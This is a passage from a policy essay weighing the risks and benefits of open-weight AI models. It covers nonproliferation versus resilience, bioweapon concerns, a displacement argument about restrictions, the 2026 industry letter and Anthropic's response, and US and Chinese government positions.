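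But Bostrom's argument makes such a limit hard to defend. If a capability could destroy civilisation, it is just as dangerous when it runs on a home computer as when it needs a data centre. A government that keeps its controls out of people's homes is relying on vaccines, repaired software and luck to deal with the attackers those controls miss.

### Power in few hands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this approach, which they call nonproliferation, would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping models secret may also neglect its other defences and so be badly prepared if somebody steals the weights. If only a few companies have full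 access to the best models, only their employees can study those models' dangers properly.

Their objection also concerns power. Narayanan and Kapoor rank the possible controllers of AI from most to least central: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and individual users. Nonproliferation puts control as high on this list as possible, while resilience, the strategy they prefer, usually puts it as low as possible. They worry most about people and institutions using AI for their own ends, which companies and governments could do.

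Hendrycks and his co-authors share part of this worry. They warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and that a state that alone had superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) could reshape the world on its own terms. They propose that several great powers hold each other back. This might prevent one country from dominating, but it would not protect citizens from their own government.

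Whether strict prevention would reduce the total danger depends on how these risks compare. Suppose it cuts the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but creates a 0.5 percent annual chance of permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the chance of tyranny is 1.5 percent instead, the total rises to about 1.6 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating any of these probabilities. That counts against confident claims on either side, including the claim that open models are safe enough.

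The best answer to the resilience argument comes from biology. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that capable models might help an attacker turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps the attackers more.

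Narayanan and Kapoor reply that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, would also work against attackers with AI. This holds only if the defences work now, and nearly all the DNA suppliers in the undercover test failed it. Until governments fix that, a few extra months of scarcity could be very valuable.

The two men also make concessions that their opponents often overlook. They accept that if superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation would be appealing and possibly necessary, and publishing open models could make superintelligence harder to control. They consider this outcome unlikely, and recommend promoting open models cautiously while preparing to change course.

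### Restrictions that push use out of sight

Strict limits on open models could also reduce how much AI use governments can see. Gomes, an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues that people who lose legal access keep using AI by finding informal channels, relying more on foreign clouds or moving to suppliers outside Western rules. Their activity then moves from places where somebody could at least partly audit it to places where hardly anyone can.

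His evidence supports part of this claim. He points to chip smuggling since 2022, and to a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls, but it doesn't show how many others gave up. The survey covers employees who break company rules, mostly with hosted chatbots, so it can't show what terrorists or criminals would do if governments restricted open weights.

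A restriction can reduce harm even if some people respond by moving to private copies that nobody monitors. Suppose 100 criminals use an open-weight model through commercial hosts, which detect and stop 30 of them. The other 70 carry out their attacks. If a ban makes 50 criminals give up and the rest move to private copies, 50 attacks remain. The ban would increase attacks only if more than 70 criminals persisted. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how many people give up and how many the hosts were already stopping, and Gomes hasn't measured either.

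Another reply to Gomes is that people can move to unmonitored copies only if such copies exist. If a rule takes effect before a developer publishes a model, users can't download that model, although they may turn to an older or foreign one. His paradox is therefore a stronger objection to banning models that are already public than to withholding new ones.

Gomes proposes combining open weights with controls in the hardware. Chips would record or prove what they are running, and chips without such proof could do only a limited amount of work. An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system. He acknowledges problems with older chips, with checking so many devices and with civil liberties. His plan would shift power to whoever designs and certifies the chips. A country that runs Gemma on its own servers to avoid depending on foreigners would still need foreign approval for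 its hardware.

### Where the parties stood in late 2026

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July started a public dispute in the United States. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions", and they don't mention China.

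Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for safety, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants strict controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

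These positions are closer than the public quarrel suggested, since both reject a general ban and support legal measures against unlawful distillation. They differ mainly on models that fail a safety test. Mandatory tests prevent access only if somebody can refuse the release, and for an open-weight model such a refusal is a ban on that model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release each model. Governments would still have to agree on who does the assessment.

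These positions closely match commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own copies, and hosting companies earn money from models they didn't have to train. DoorDash, which also signed the letter, uses Chinese open-weight models. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks and other critics called this possible regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI, which the article had grouped with Anthropic, then signed the letter.

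The American government was more concerned with Chinese models than with open weights in general. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese labs in 2025. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on them, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3. In November the government turned to compute instead, with its rule on renting chips abroad.

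The same month, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published a report on American companies' reliance on Chinese models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the report attributes the models' appeal largely to price, since American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks but praises its recommendation that the United States develop competitive open models.

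The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests how Washington could get the leading American laboratories to publish capable open-weight models. The laboratories want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security, and in return they would have to publish such models on a regular schedule after independent tests. The proposal serves a national interest in having the world build on American technology. It would also make more capabilities impossible to recall, so the quality of the tests would matter a great deal.

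China's government also wants both openness and control. Webster points out that President Xi's July speech called first for openness, then for secure and controllable AI. The draft export rules of October would likewise allow foreign customers to use hosted services but restrict exports of the largest models' core technology. China gains influence when foreign companies build on its models, and the House report calls this a deliberate strategy. But China also has an interest in keeping its most advanced technology at home.

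Companies and countries that use Chinese models have no say in this decision. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. They can keep the models they have, but Beijing may decide whether they get the next ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, is about what losing access to open weights would mean for AI sovereignty.

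### Disagreements of fact and of value

The parties disagree less about how quickly AI capabilities spread than about how much a lead of a few months is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable. The value of such a short lead depends on how quickly defenders can use it.

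The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Tests before release can measure how much a model would help somebody make a weapon, but not how many people would try. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how attackers use AI, which could also settle part of the argument about displacement. But even extensive research is unlikely to produce a reliable annual rate for events that have never happened.

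People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that publishing a model would raise the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and that cheap medical software based on it would save 2,000 lives a year. The added risk would cause an average of 1,000 more deaths a year, so someone who compares averages would publish the model, but someone who thinks a society should not gamble with a disaster of that size would withhold it.

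Another objection to control is that it limits liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than open models. Supporters of prevention can answer that states forbid private citizens to own plutonium without waiting for someone to build a bomb. Both sides accept some precautions, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts people who have done nothing wrong.

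People who agree about liberty at home still disagree about equality between states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. If the United States and China restricted frontier models together, they would create a similar division, and their companies would profit from it. A government that trusts neither of them could reasonably accept a somewhat more dangerous world in exchange for a copy of a frontier model that nobody can switch off.
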